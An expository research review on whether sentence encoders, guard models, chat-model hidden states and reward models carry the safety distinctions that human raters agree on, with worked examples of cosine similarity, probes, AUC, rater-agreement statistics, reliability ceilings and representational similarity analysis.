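# Which learned representations carry the safety distinctions people agree on, and how to tell

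## The question, and what a representation is

Machine-learning systems that process text, such as chatbots, search engines and content filters, convert each text into one or more lists of numbers, and every later step works on those lists. Researchers call such a list a representation. People who judge whether an AI response is safe agree on some distinctions and differ on others, and it is an open question which representations carry the distinctions they agree on. The answer matters to developers because they use representations to filter responses and to monitor and train models.

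Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to mix bleach and ammonia to clean a bathroom. It could reply, "No, mixing bleach and ammonia is dangerous, even with the window open." Or it could reply, "Yes, mixing bleach and ammonia is safe, even with the window closed." The two replies have the same topic, about the same length and mostly the same words, but nearly everyone would call the second unsafe because the mixture gives off toxic gas. If a model detects that difference in safety, it must encode the difference somewhere in its numbers.

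Safety datasets contain real pairs of this sort. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) contains 265,000 question-answer pairs with safety labels, drawn from about 44,600 questions, so many questions have several answers. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on applying written safety policies, notes that a harmful question with a harmless answer can count as safe because the label applies to the answer. A model that represents only the question's topic therefore cannot distinguish a safe answer from an unsafe answer to the same question.

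### Vectors, similarity and directions

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow from a fixed origin to a point. Suppose a toy model encodes every text as three numbers. It encodes the warning as (10, 4, 1) and the go-ahead as (10, 4, −1). A second warning, worded differently, "Keep those two apart, the fumes can kill you", becomes (6, 8, 1). The two large numbers depend on the subject and wording, and the small last number depends on the advice.

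The usual measure of likeness between two vectors is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b, the dot product, is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and ‖a‖ is the length of arrow a. Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite arrows. It is 115/117, or about 0.98, for the warning and the go-ahead, but only 0.86 for the two warnings. A similarity search starting from the warning would therefore return the dangerous go-ahead before the other warning.

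Real models can behave like the toy example. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) compares a participant's opinion, that something should be legal and that religion has no place in politics, with two rewrites. One reverses the stance by changing a few words, and the other keeps the stance but words it differently. A widely used type of text encoder gave the reversed version a higher similarity to the original (0.87) than it gave the restatement (0.82).

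A direction is a fixed vector in the same space. If it has length 1, the projection of a text onto it is the dot product of the two vectors, which serves as a score. In the toy model, the direction (0, 0, 1) gives both warnings a score of 1 and the go-ahead −1, so it separates the warnings from the go-ahead, a distinction that cosine similarity got wrong. A linear readout is slightly more general: it is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the text's vector plus a constant, with a cut-off if the output has to be a label. Researchers call such a readout a probe when they fit it to labelled examples without changing the underlying model.

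The average vector of many safe replies shows where safe replies lie, but not in which direction the unsafe ones lie from them. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) makes this point about filters that score a reply by its similarity to a safe average. Subtracting the unsafe average from the safe one gives a direction from unsafe to safe.

Real vectors are much longer than three numbers. The two sentence encoders that Kadadekar tested output vectors of 384 and 768 numbers. A real model also doesn't usually reserve one number for one idea. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, report that single units often respond to several unrelated concepts, which is why researchers look for directions spread over many units. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is itself a hypothesis.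 Linear readouts work for some concepts, which supports the hypothesis for those concepts, but there are known counterexamples to the claim that it holds for all. A linear readout that fails is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

The two kinds of vector that matter most in this report are hidden states and embeddings. A transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector. Each layer of the network computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. A 15-token reply in a model with 30 layers therefore has about 450 hidden states, and a researcher who wants one representation of the reply must choose a layer and a token, or average over several. An embedding is a single vector for the whole text. *On The Role of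 Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the common way to obtain one, which is to run the text through a language model and pool the token vectors into one.

### Four places to look

Four kinds of model supply the representations that researchers have examined for safety distinctions, and developers train each of them for a different purpose.

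Developers train general sentence encoders to place the embeddings of related texts close together. Training raises the similarity within pairs, such as a question and its answer or a title and its abstract, and lowers the similarity to unrelated texts. Blair and colleagues observe that this rewards closeness between texts on the same topic, even when no one person could endorse both.

Safety-trained encoders and guard models learn from safety labels to mark a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe and, in some cases, to name the kind of harm. Meta's Llama Guard 2, for example, classifies both prompts and responses.

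Chat models first learn to continue text, then to answer as their developers want, which includes refusing harmful instructions. Their hidden states are the intermediate results they compute while producing an answer. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in these states for the harmfulness of an instruction and another for refusal, so a readout that seems to detect harm may instead detect that the model is about to refuse.

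Reward models learn from human choices between two replies to give the preferred reply a higher score. Developers then use the scores to train other models or to select among their outputs. People may prefer a reply because it is safe or because it is useful, and a reward model trained on a single overall preference mixes the two. Ji and colleagues collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and trained one model on each.

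These purposes suggest where to look first, but they don't determine what a representation contains. An encoder trained on topical pairs may still encode the difference between "safe" and "dangerous", even if only weakly. Training a guard model strongly encourages it to separate the warning from the go-ahead, but does much less to make it represent how bad the go-ahead is.

### The label, the order and the likeness of harms

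People make at least three kinds of judgement about safety. They judge whether a response is safe or unsafe (the label), how bad an unsafe response is (the order), and which harms resemble each other (the similarity relations). Shared safety structure is the part of these judgements on which people reliably agree, and rating studies are needed to measure how large that part is.

The label is the coarsest level. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which describes a method for training chat models under safety constraints, counts an answer as safe only if it is free of risk in all 14 harm categories. An answer that encourages violence and one that encourages cruelty to animals therefore get the same label, "unsafe".

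Ji and colleagues rank harms in three grades of severity, defined by their impact and the response they call for. Minor harm needs no outside help, moderate harm needs professional or government intervention, and severe harm affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. Other scales order the same harms differently. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) has a language model grade responses on four levels that combine severity with likelihood, so a grave but extremely improbable harm rates as negligible, though it would rate as severe by impact alone. Researchers testing whether a representation carries the order of harms therefore have to specify which scale they mean.

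Such datasets provide more indirect evidence about similarity relations. Among the 19 harm categories of Ji and colleagues, economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55, and insults are also correlated with discrimination. These correlations reflect how often annotators assign both categories to the same item. This is related to perceived similarity, but a person may find two harms very similar even if they rarely occur in the same answer.

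A representation can carry one level without carrying another. The example here assumes that a model fulfils each of four requests. The severity grades follow the examples in Ji and colleagues' guidelines.

| Request | Label | Severity | Kind of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how hospitals protect patient records | Safe | None | None |
| Pass on a friend's phone number without asking her | Unsafe | Minor | Privacy |
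| Publish millions of stolen health records | Unsafe | Severe | Privacy |
| Advertise a fake investment fund | Unsafe | Moderate | Economic crime |

A representation that assigns 0 to the hospital explanation and 1 to everything else carries only the label. One that assigns 0, 1, 3 and 2 down the table also carries the order, and a cut-off between 0 and 1 recovers the label. But it places the phone number closer to the investment fund than to the stolen records, whereas a person sorting by kind of harm would put the two privacy cases together. A representation of topic alone groups the privacy cases correctly and keeps the investment fund apart, but it also puts the harmless explanation of hospital records right beside the stolen records.

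### Decoded, prominent and used

Saying that a representation "carries" a safety distinction can mean that a readout can decode the distinction from it, that the distinction is prominent in the distances between inputs in the representation, or that the model uses the distinction to produce its output. Writers often switch between these claims, although each can be true while the others are false.

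Decoding requires a readout and labelled examples that were not used to fit it. The most common measure of success is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen safe item scores higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Suppose three safe replies score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unsafe replies score 0.6 and 0.2. The safe reply scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value well below 0.5 means that unsafe replies tend to score higher. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it is unaffected by the choice of cut-off and does not show how many safe replies a given cut-off would block.

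AUC also depends on how else the safe and unsafe items differ. If all the unsafe replies in a dataset concern weapons and all the safe ones concern cooking, a score for topic reaches an AUC of 1 but would still be useless on the bathroom question. Comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt removes most of this advantage. Kadadekar found that predictions from the prompt alone can be strong on full datasets but fall to near chance on these matched replies.

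Prominence is how much of the variation in a representation goes with the distinction. In the toy model, the advice was easy to decode but had almost no effect on cosine similarity. Multiplying the last number of every vector by 20 lowers the similarity between the warning and the go-ahead from 0.98 to −0.55, yet a readout that divides that number by 20 returns exactly the same scores as before. The same issue arises outside the toy model. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved that, under standard assumptions, two models with identical output scores can differ in their final hidden states by a linear change of coordinates. Linear readouts can be converted between the two sets of coordinates without loss, but cosine similarities generally change.

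A feature's prominence in a representation is also a poor guide to how much the network uses it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, one simple and one complex, and reported both without error on new data. The simple feature accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the network's last internal layer and the complex one for about 5 percent. An observer who looked only at distances between vectors would conclude that the network made little use of the complex feature. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to an assumption behind most similarity measures, that large differences between vectors matter more than small ones. Prominence is still worth testing separately, because searching, clustering and filtering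 by similarity mostly pick up prominent features.

Whether a model uses a distinction is a causal question, so the only direct test is to change the representation and observe whether the output changes. Barez and colleagues warn that a hidden state can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe recovered the right value from a language model's last layer in 74 percent of the trials where the model had output the wrong one, 37 times the rate of guessing. Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, swapping certain middle-layer states changed the model's answer even though probes recovered little about the count from those states.

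Even a direction that affects behaviour may mix features the model uses with features it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) analysed a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They divided the hidden state into 16,384 features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and, separately, by estimated influence on whether the model answered "True" or "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked high on both lists reversed up to 27 percent of the model's answers. Removing features that ranked high only for alignment with the probe reversed 6 percent, and removing random features reversed 1 percent. The gap was smaller, 12 against 9 percent, when the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Alignment with a probe is thus some guide to which features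 the model uses, but not a reliable one.

What counts as using a safety distinction differs among the four kinds of model. A chat model answers or refuses, a guard model issues a label and a reward model issues a score, so an experimenter can alter a hidden state in any of them and see how the output changes. A sentence encoder outputs only an embedding, so whether a safety distinction in the embedding is used depends on the system built on top of it.

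## Rating studies: what people agree on when they judge safety

Testing whether a representation carries a safety distinction requires items with safety labels, and those labels ultimately come from people. If people label the same item differently, no representation can match all of them, and a low score may be due more to disagreement among the raters than to the model. Before judging a representation against human judgments, researchers therefore need to know how far people agree on how to label harms, how to rank them and how similar they are.

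### A hundred raters for each conversation

Most labelling projects collect three to five ratings per item, which is too few to tell whether raters disagree because the item is divisive or because one of them was careless. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more. They drew two sets from about 8,000 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. DICES-990 has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from a pool of 173 raters in India and the United States. For DICES-350, 123 raters in the US each judged all 350 conversations. The researchers dropped 19 of these raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

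In DICES-350, raters judged the chatbot's last reply by answering 16 safety questions in five groups: harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation, and violations of content policy such as promoting a brand. They could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure". A "yes" to any question made the rater's overall judgement "unsafe", so two raters could both judge a reply unsafe for unrelated reasons, and a rater who was strict on a single question would often disagree with everyone else. Of the 36,400 overall judgements, just over 60 percent were "safe", 33 percent "unsafe" and 6 percent "unsure".

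Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, measured agreement in DICES-350 with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (expected disagreement)

The observed term is how often two raters disagree about the same conversation. The expected term is how often they would disagree if each kept their usual mix of answers but assigned them at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.16 among women and 0.19 among men. If raters called two-thirds of conversations safe and the rest unsafe, two raters answering at random would agree 56 percent of the time, and an alpha of 0.17 would correspond to agreement 63 percent of the time. Prabhakaran and colleagues suspect that alpha overcorrects when one answer is much more common than the other, and their other measures gave higher values. Even so, one person's label in this dataset poorly predicts another's.

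Group differences explain only part of this. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect. When the researchers combined race and gender, alpha ranged from 0.073 among Asian women to 0.238 among Latine women, with 0.218 among White men and 0.114 among White women. They also divided the agreement within each group by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared group view. The ratio was 1.26 for White men, who chose "safe" over "unsafe" by nearly three to one, compared with about two to one overall. It was 0.54 for Asian women, who agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

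These group results are tentative. The dataset includes only nine Asian women, and among the ratios for race and gender combined, only the one for White men remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In every group that differed significantly, alpha was below 0.24, so members of the same group also disagreed a great deal with one another.

### The same people agree more on easier material

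Agreement depends heavily on which items people see. For *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled 1,050 prompt-response pairs and agreed on 92.57 percent of them, but both considered most of the pairs harmless. One person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. These counts imply that both marked 93 pairs and at least one marked 171, so they agreed on only 54 percent of the pairs that either found harmful. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.66.

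People agree less about specialised harms. In *DisaBench* (2026), a set of tests for harms to disabled people, annotators labelled responses as harmful or safe. Kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72, and annotators disputed 143 of 525 pairs. Denials of human rights and harmful advice about identity caused the most disputes.

People's safety judgments also depend on whether they are judging a prompt or a response. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, two people labeled prompts together with their responses. Existing labels for the prompts alone matched one person's labels only 61 percent of the time and the other's only 57 percent. Most of the mismatches occurred because models had answered malicious prompts safely. Labels for prompts are therefore the wrong target for testing representations of responses.

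### How bad, on a scale from 0 to 100

A safe/unsafe label cannot show whether people agree on how to rank harms. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PLURIHARMS* with 150 prompts and a scale from 0 to 100. They used a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write eleven versions of each of 5,692 prompts, with intended harm levels from 0.0 to 1.0. For firearms, the lowest-level version is a request for the legal steps to buy a gun, the middle one is a question about whether "private sales" are really untraceable, and the highest is a request for a guide to smuggling and selling illegal guns.

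The researchers then chose 150 prompts to provoke disagreement. They aimed to have 64 percent of the prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.6 and only 1 percent at each extreme. One hundred people in the US rated all 150, imagining that an AI assistant gave each prompt a helpful and accurate answer. The study therefore measured how people in one country judge requests in English, and it underestimates how much they would agree on ordinary requests.

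The Spearman correlation between the intended levels and the average ratings was 0.59, where 1 means both rank the prompts in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Raters disagreed most about prompts at levels 0.4 to 0.8. One such prompt was a question about which objects academic literature most often records in self-harm incidents. A student, a worried parent or a person in danger could ask it.

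People agreed much more at the extremes. As a check, Li and colleagues added six prompts from other datasets. The three plainly harmful ones were rated 92.0 on average, and the three plainly harmless ones 6.6. People therefore agree most about ranking clearly harmful prompts above clearly harmless ones, and less about how to order the borderline prompts that make up most of the dataset.

Li and colleagues then examined what drove the ratings. Automated tools had tagged each prompt with the harmful actions, harmful effects and human values it involved. A regression on 42 of these features, including the intended harm level, explained 27.3 percent of the variance. Direct, physical and imminent dangers, including harm to children, self-harm and criminal activity, raised ratings, as did features concerning fundamental rights and fairness. Psychological harm, social harm and institutional matters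 such as cultural diversity and inclusion lowered them.

The regression holds the other features constant, so a negative coefficient for psychological harm means that prompts with more of it received lower ratings than otherwise similar prompts. It does not mean that people consider psychological harm harmless. Errors by the tagging tools would affect the coefficients.

Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, and more educated, male or liberal people gave lower ones. Including interactions between traits, such as political views and experience of online toxicity, raised the share to 6.9 percent. Li and colleagues point out that the share is low partly because everyone rated the same deliberately varied prompts. Individuals may still differ substantially, because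 a regression on these traits can't capture disagreement between people of the same age, education and politics.

People often rank harms in the same order even when they use the rating scale differently. The four annotators of *DisaBench* had median harm ratings ranging from 2 to 4, but their rankings of harm categories were almost identical (correlation 0.99). In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), people rated the harmfulness of outputs from eight models. There was a related pattern for Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5, where raters mostly disagreed by one step on the scale. Larger disagreements were more common for Mistral's models. Researchers testing whether a representation carries the order of harms should therefore compare rankings, since exact ratings also reflect how each person uses the scale.

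### Labels made to a rulebook

Rating studies of this depth cover a few hundred items. Researchers who fit probes or train guard models need many more, and often use two datasets from Peking University. For the earlier one, *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer questions that people had written to provoke harmful replies, and about 70 workers labelled the answers. The larger *BeaverTails* release contains 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, about 3.3 per pair, and 55 percent of the labels are "unsafe".

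The workers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe by checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked several answers to the same question, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. They agreed on 81.68 percent of the safety labels but only 60.91 percent of the harmlessness comparisons.

Correcting for chance makes the difference clearer. With 55 percent "unsafe" labels, two random labels would agree about 51 percent of the time, so 81.68 percent agreement corresponds to about 0.63 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For a choice between two answers, chance is 50 percent, so 60.91 percent corresponds to about 0.22. Some of those choices are settled in advance by the rule that a safe answer must rank above an unsafe one, so agreement about which of two unsafe answers is worse is probably lower still. The almost identical rankings in *DisaBench* are based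 on category averages, and people agree much less about the order of individual answers.

The workers agreed on labels partly because they were trained. The researchers selected them from about 200 candidates, and each had to match the researchers' answers on at least 90 percent of a test. During the first two weeks, the researchers rejected every batch of labels. Workers disagreed about whether a harmless answer also has to be correct, and about how an assistant should discuss topics such as gun control. Over two months, agreement in quality checks rose from 60–70 percent to 88–92 percent, largely because the researchers replaced one broad question with the 14 specific ones. The labels therefore show how consistently people can apply a detailed policy, rather than how much untrained people agree. The team acknowledges that its workers had similar cultural backgrounds.

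*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tested how stable such labels are by having language models relabel BeaverTails. Any two models gave conflicting labels to 10 to 20 percent of the samples. The paper infers that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels, which is consistent with 10 to 20 percent of the smaller release of about 30,000 pairs. Disagreement between models may not predict disagreement between people, but the workers' own disagreement rate of 18 percent is within the same range.

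For the later dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF*, OpenAI's GPT-4 suggested labels, each with an analysis, and a team of 28 annotators revised them. GPT-4 then checked a fifth of each batch before human reviewers checked a smaller sample. Ji and colleagues introduced this procedure because manual labels had remained inconsistent even after extensive training. They report agreement of 82.3 percent between crowdworkers and GPT-4, 83.8 percent between crowdworkers and researchers, and 88.2 percent between the project manager and researchers.

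GPT-4's involvement makes it harder to use these labels as a human standard. Annotators who see the same suggestion may agree because they both accept it. A model trained on GPT-4's outputs could also match the labels by reproducing patterns in those outputs, without being any closer to human judgement.

Labels can also change with the rubric. *CourtGuard* judged answers from *PKU-SafeRLHF* under a rubric aligned with that of MLCommons, an industry consortium. The labels that changed were mostly for borderline answers that stated facts relevant to a harm in a neutral tone, which could count as assistance under the new rubric. Telling someone they can mix bleach and ammonia would be unsafe under both rubrics, but a neutral account of how a type of fraud works, for example, could be labeled differently.

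Labelling rules also affect the correlations between harm categories. The annotation guide for *PKU-SafeRLHF* allows annotators to omit a category when its harm is much smaller than the other harms in the same answer. A violent act that also costs the victim money may therefore be labelled only as violence. Studies that ask people directly which harms are alike avoid this problem.

### The reliability ceiling

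Disagreement among raters limits how well any model can match their ratings. We can work out this limit by treating each rating as the sum of the average rating the whole population of raters would give the item and one rater's deviation from that average. Single-rater reliability is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items' averages. If it is 0.3, these differences account for 30 percent of the variance and personal deviations for 70 percent.

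Averaging the ratings of k people leaves the differences between items intact and divides the variance of the deviations by k. For ten raters, the deviations shrink from 0.7 to 0.07, and reliability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07), or 0.81. The general rule is the Spearman-Brown formula, in which r is the reliability of one rater:

reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Even a model that outputs the exact population average for every item would have a correlation below 1 with the observed ratings, because those ratings deviate from the average in ways the model cannot predict. The highest possible correlation, called the reliability ceiling, is the square root of the reliability. The table shows this ceiling for a single-rater reliability of 0.3.

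| Raters averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Score of 0.5 as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 91 percent |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 67 percent |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 56 percent |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 51 percent |

A model's correlation of 0.5 is close to the highest possible when each item has one rating, but far below it when each item has ten. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of raters and their reliability. Label noise also limits the AUC, but by a different formula.

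A reliability of 0.3 for a single rater is realistic. The prompt features in *PLURIHARMS* explained 27 percent of the variance in ratings, so differences between prompts must account for at least about that much. If a single rater's reliability is 0.27, the average of 100 raters has a reliability of 0.97, and its correlation with the intended harm levels could be as high as 0.99. The observed correlation was 0.59, so noise among raters explains almost none of the shortfall from 1. The language model that wrote the prompts must have ordered them differently from people, although the concentration of prompts in the middle of the range also lowers the correlation.

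The smaller release of BeaverTails has one label per answer. If we take the chance-corrected agreement of 0.63 as the reliability of one worker, the ceiling is 0.79 for a single label and 0.92 for the average of 3.3 labels.

Ceilings also matter for comparisons between groups. If alpha is used as the single-rater reliability in DICES-350, the ceiling is about 0.64 for the average rating of its nine Asian women and about 0.89 for that of its twelve Latine women. A model that captured both groups' underlying views equally well would still correlate less with the Asian women's ratings. An auditor comparing only raw correlations could mistake this difference for bias in the model.

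The calculation assumes that the raters are a random sample from the population and that their deviations are independent. Workers trained on the same rulebook or shown the same GPT-4 suggestion share some of their deviations. Averaging does not remove these shared deviations, and they raise the apparent reliability. The ceiling is then how closely a model could match that team, which may be closer than it could match people in general.

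### Average the ratings or model the disagreement

Researchers disagree about what to do with ratings that conflict. Many average them or take a majority vote. A content filter has to allow or block each reply, so somebody must settle on one answer. Averages are also reproducible, since a second group of 100 similar people would give nearly the same averages. The small effect of personal traits in *PLURIHARMS* also supports this approach, because an average hides less if demographic groups differ little.

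Li and colleagues argue instead for modelling the disagreement. An average rating of 50 can mean that everyone chose 50, or that half chose 0 and half chose 100, in which case the average describes nobody's opinion. Aroyo and colleagues likewise treat safety as dependent on social and cultural context, and they published the full distribution of ratings along with the raters' backgrounds. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that a majority vote can erase the views of minorities.

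The two sides differ mainly on how much of the disagreement reflects stable differences in what people believe. If a person's answers change from day to day, there is little to model. Li and colleagues have some evidence of stability, since language models predicted a person's ratings more accurately after seeing examples of that person's earlier ratings. But part of this gain may come from learning that someone rates everything high, which reflects how they use the scale rather than what they consider harmful. Prabhakaran and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by poor rater training. Asking the same people to rate the same items twice would help, because careless answers should change more often than answers based on conviction.

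In studies of shared safety structure, the average rating is the right target when raters agree, but it is misleading when they split into groups with different judgements. Researchers can keep both the average and the spread of ratings for each item, and report results separately for low-spread and high-spread items. A representation that fails on low-spread items is missing distinctions that people share. Failure on high-spread items is much weaker evidence of a missing distinction, because people share no single judgement about those items.

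### When raters agree and are wrong

Reliable ratings can still be wrong. If every rater makes the same mistake, reliability is perfect and adding raters will not correct it. Raters may share a mistake because they lack knowledge or because the text leaves out a fact on which its safety depends. Someone who doesn't know that bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed could approve advice to mix them. A question about the lethal dose of a medicine reads the same whether a nurse or a suicidal person asks it.

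The annotation guide for BeaverTails probably leads workers to make the same error. It tells them to label an answer unsafe if it says that eating 4,000 milligrams of salt is safe as long as one controls other sources, which the guide calls a scientific error. But four grams of salt is below the World Health Organization's recommended limit of five grams a day for adults, so the answer is roughly right. Workers who followed the guide would all apply the same wrong label, which would raise the agreement rate.

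In DICES, Google's trust and safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and five others verified the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority vote for 34 percent of the conversations. Only the expert label was unsafe in 30 percent of cases, and only the majority vote was unsafe in 4 percent. With 104 raters per conversation, chance explains little of this imbalance.

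Ordinary people may overlook dangers that experts recognise. Alternatively, both groups may rank the conversations in much the same order, with experts applying a lower threshold for calling one unsafe. That would also explain why, in almost all disagreements, the experts chose "unsafe" and the other raters chose "safe". Researchers could test this second explanation by checking whether the conversations that experts labelled unsafe received more "unsafe" votes from the other raters than the rest did, even when those votes fell short of a majority. The experts are not an independent source of truth either, since they also write the guidelines for raters and may be applying company policy.

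Datasets can hide the problem by excluding difficult items. The guide for *PKU-SafeRLHF* has annotators set aside questions that require expert knowledge of programming, finance or physics. This is sensible for quality control, but it removes many of the cases in which ordinary raters would miss a danger. High agreement on the remaining items therefore doesn't show that raters would judge technical hazards correctly.

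Human judgement is still a useful target despite this objection, but the objection limits what a match with it can prove. People's ratings are the right evidence for whether a representation carries the distinctions they agree on, even when their judgements are mistaken. Testing whether a filter built on that representation would prevent harm requires expert labels or facts about consequences. Matching raters and preventing harm can conflict. A model that labels a mixture as toxic when most raters would miss the danger will score below the reliability ceiling because it is right, so researchers should examine the items on which a model and its raters differ before counting them as the model's errors.

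## Similarity studies: whether models group actions as people do

Labels and severity scores don't capture the third kind of safety judgement, how much two harms resemble each other. Some researchers ask people how similar things are and compare the answers with the distances between a model's vectors. These studies show which models group things roughly as people do, but most use everyday words rather than harmful actions.

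### How to compare a person's similarities with a model's

A person's ratings and a 768-number embedding have no units in common, so we can't compare them number by number. Representational similarity analysis instead measures how similar the items are to one another within each set, then compares the two patterns of similarity. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the method for brain recordings, but it also applies to human judgements and the layers of a neural network.

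The researcher chooses a set of items and asks people to rate how similar the items in each pair are. A set of 50 items has 1,225 pairs. The researcher then computes how similar the model's representations are for each pair, usually with the cosine, and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because there is seldom a reason to expect a linear relation between the lists. For example, a model's cosines can all lie between 0.6 and 0.9 and still rank the pairs in the same order as people's ratings.

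Here is an invented example with four actions:

- A: steal sweets from a child
- B: embezzle from an employer
- C: buy sweets for a child
- D: audit the employer's accounts

| Pair | Human similarity | Rank | Embedding similarity | Rank | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (both wrong) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| C and D (both fine) | 0.7 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| B and D (both about the employer) | 0.4 | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
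| A and C (both about sweets) | 0.3 | 4 | 0.9 | 1 | 9 |
| B and C (nothing shared) | 0.2 | 5 | 0.1 | 6 | 1 |
| A and D (nothing shared) | 0.1 | 6 | 0.2 | 5 | 1 |

When no ranks are tied, the Spearman correlation for m pairs is

ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared rank differences) / (m(m² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/210, or 0.43.

The embedding has the wrong nearest neighbour for all four actions, even though its positive correlation looks like a moderate success. It puts stealing sweets next to buying them, and embezzlement next to the audit. The positive score comes entirely from the two pairs that have nothing in common, and without them the correlation is −0.8. A representation of topic and a representation of wrongness both place those pairs furthest apart, but for different reasons.

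Researchers can expose this by adding templates, which are similarity lists written from a hypothesis. A wrongness template gives 1 to the pairs AB and CD and 0 to the rest, and a topic template gives 1 to AC and BD. Because templates contain many ties, Nili and colleagues recommend a different rank correlation, Kendall's tau-a. It is the number of times both lists put two pairs in the same order, minus the number of times they put them in opposite orders, divided by the number of ways to choose two pairs (15 in this example). The human similarities score 0.53 on the wrongness template and 0 on the topic template, while the embedding scores the reverse, a difference that the overall 0.43 doesn't show.

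Each item occurs in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and an ordinary significance test would overstate the significance of a correlation. The toolbox instead shuffles the item labels many times to estimate how high a correlation chance alone would produce. The method measures how prominent a distinction is in an embedding, not whether it can be decoded, so a probe might still find wrongness in an embedding that scores 0 on the wrongness template.

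### A theory of why similarity should matter

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) is the fullest test on morally loaded material. It examines whether a learner whose similarity judgments match people's also learns their values faster and makes fewer harmful choices while learning. For example, a household robot that is penalized for taking candy should then avoid other actions its owner would consider similar, without having to try each one.

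Their argument concerns a teacher who has rated some actions and a student who has to predict the ratings of new ones. The student uses Gaussian process regression, a method that gives similar items similar predicted values:

predicted ratings = K\*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

y contains the known ratings, and K contains the similarities among the rated actions. K\* contains the similarities between rated and new actions, which determine how much each known rating counts towards the predicted rating of a new action. K⁻¹ corrects for rated actions that largely duplicate each other.

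Suppose the teacher has rated two of the four invented actions, stealing sweets at 10 out of 100 and auditing the accounts at 90, and the student works with deviations from 50. With the human similarities, the formula predicts 28 for embezzling and 68 for buying sweets, but with the embedding's similarities it predicts 70 and 20. Both of the embedding's predictions are on the wrong side of 50, even though its similarities have a correlation of 0.43 with people's.

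Wynn and colleagues argue that the student's prediction error grows steadily as its similarities depart from the teacher's. If the two sets of similarities have correlation ρ and spread σ, the typical gap between them is σ√(2(1 − ρ)). They derive that prediction error grows in proportion to errors in K\*, the student's similarities between new actions and the ones it knows. Errors in K, its similarities among the known actions, have a smaller effect.

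Wynn and colleagues make strong simplifications to derive the formula for the gap. They treat every similarity as an independent random draw and assume that teacher and student similarities have the same average and spread. Real similarities are not independent, because two actions that both closely resemble a third usually resemble each other.

A more serious simplification is the assumption, in the case with two rated actions, that the new action is equally similar to both. The similarities then don't show which rated action the new one resembles, and in the sweets example the prediction is 50 for any new action. The general case makes the same assumption for any number of rated actions, so a student can differ from the teacher only by making all similarities of one type too high or too low together. The experiments measure the rank order of the pairs, which can stay the same even when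 these errors change the predictions.

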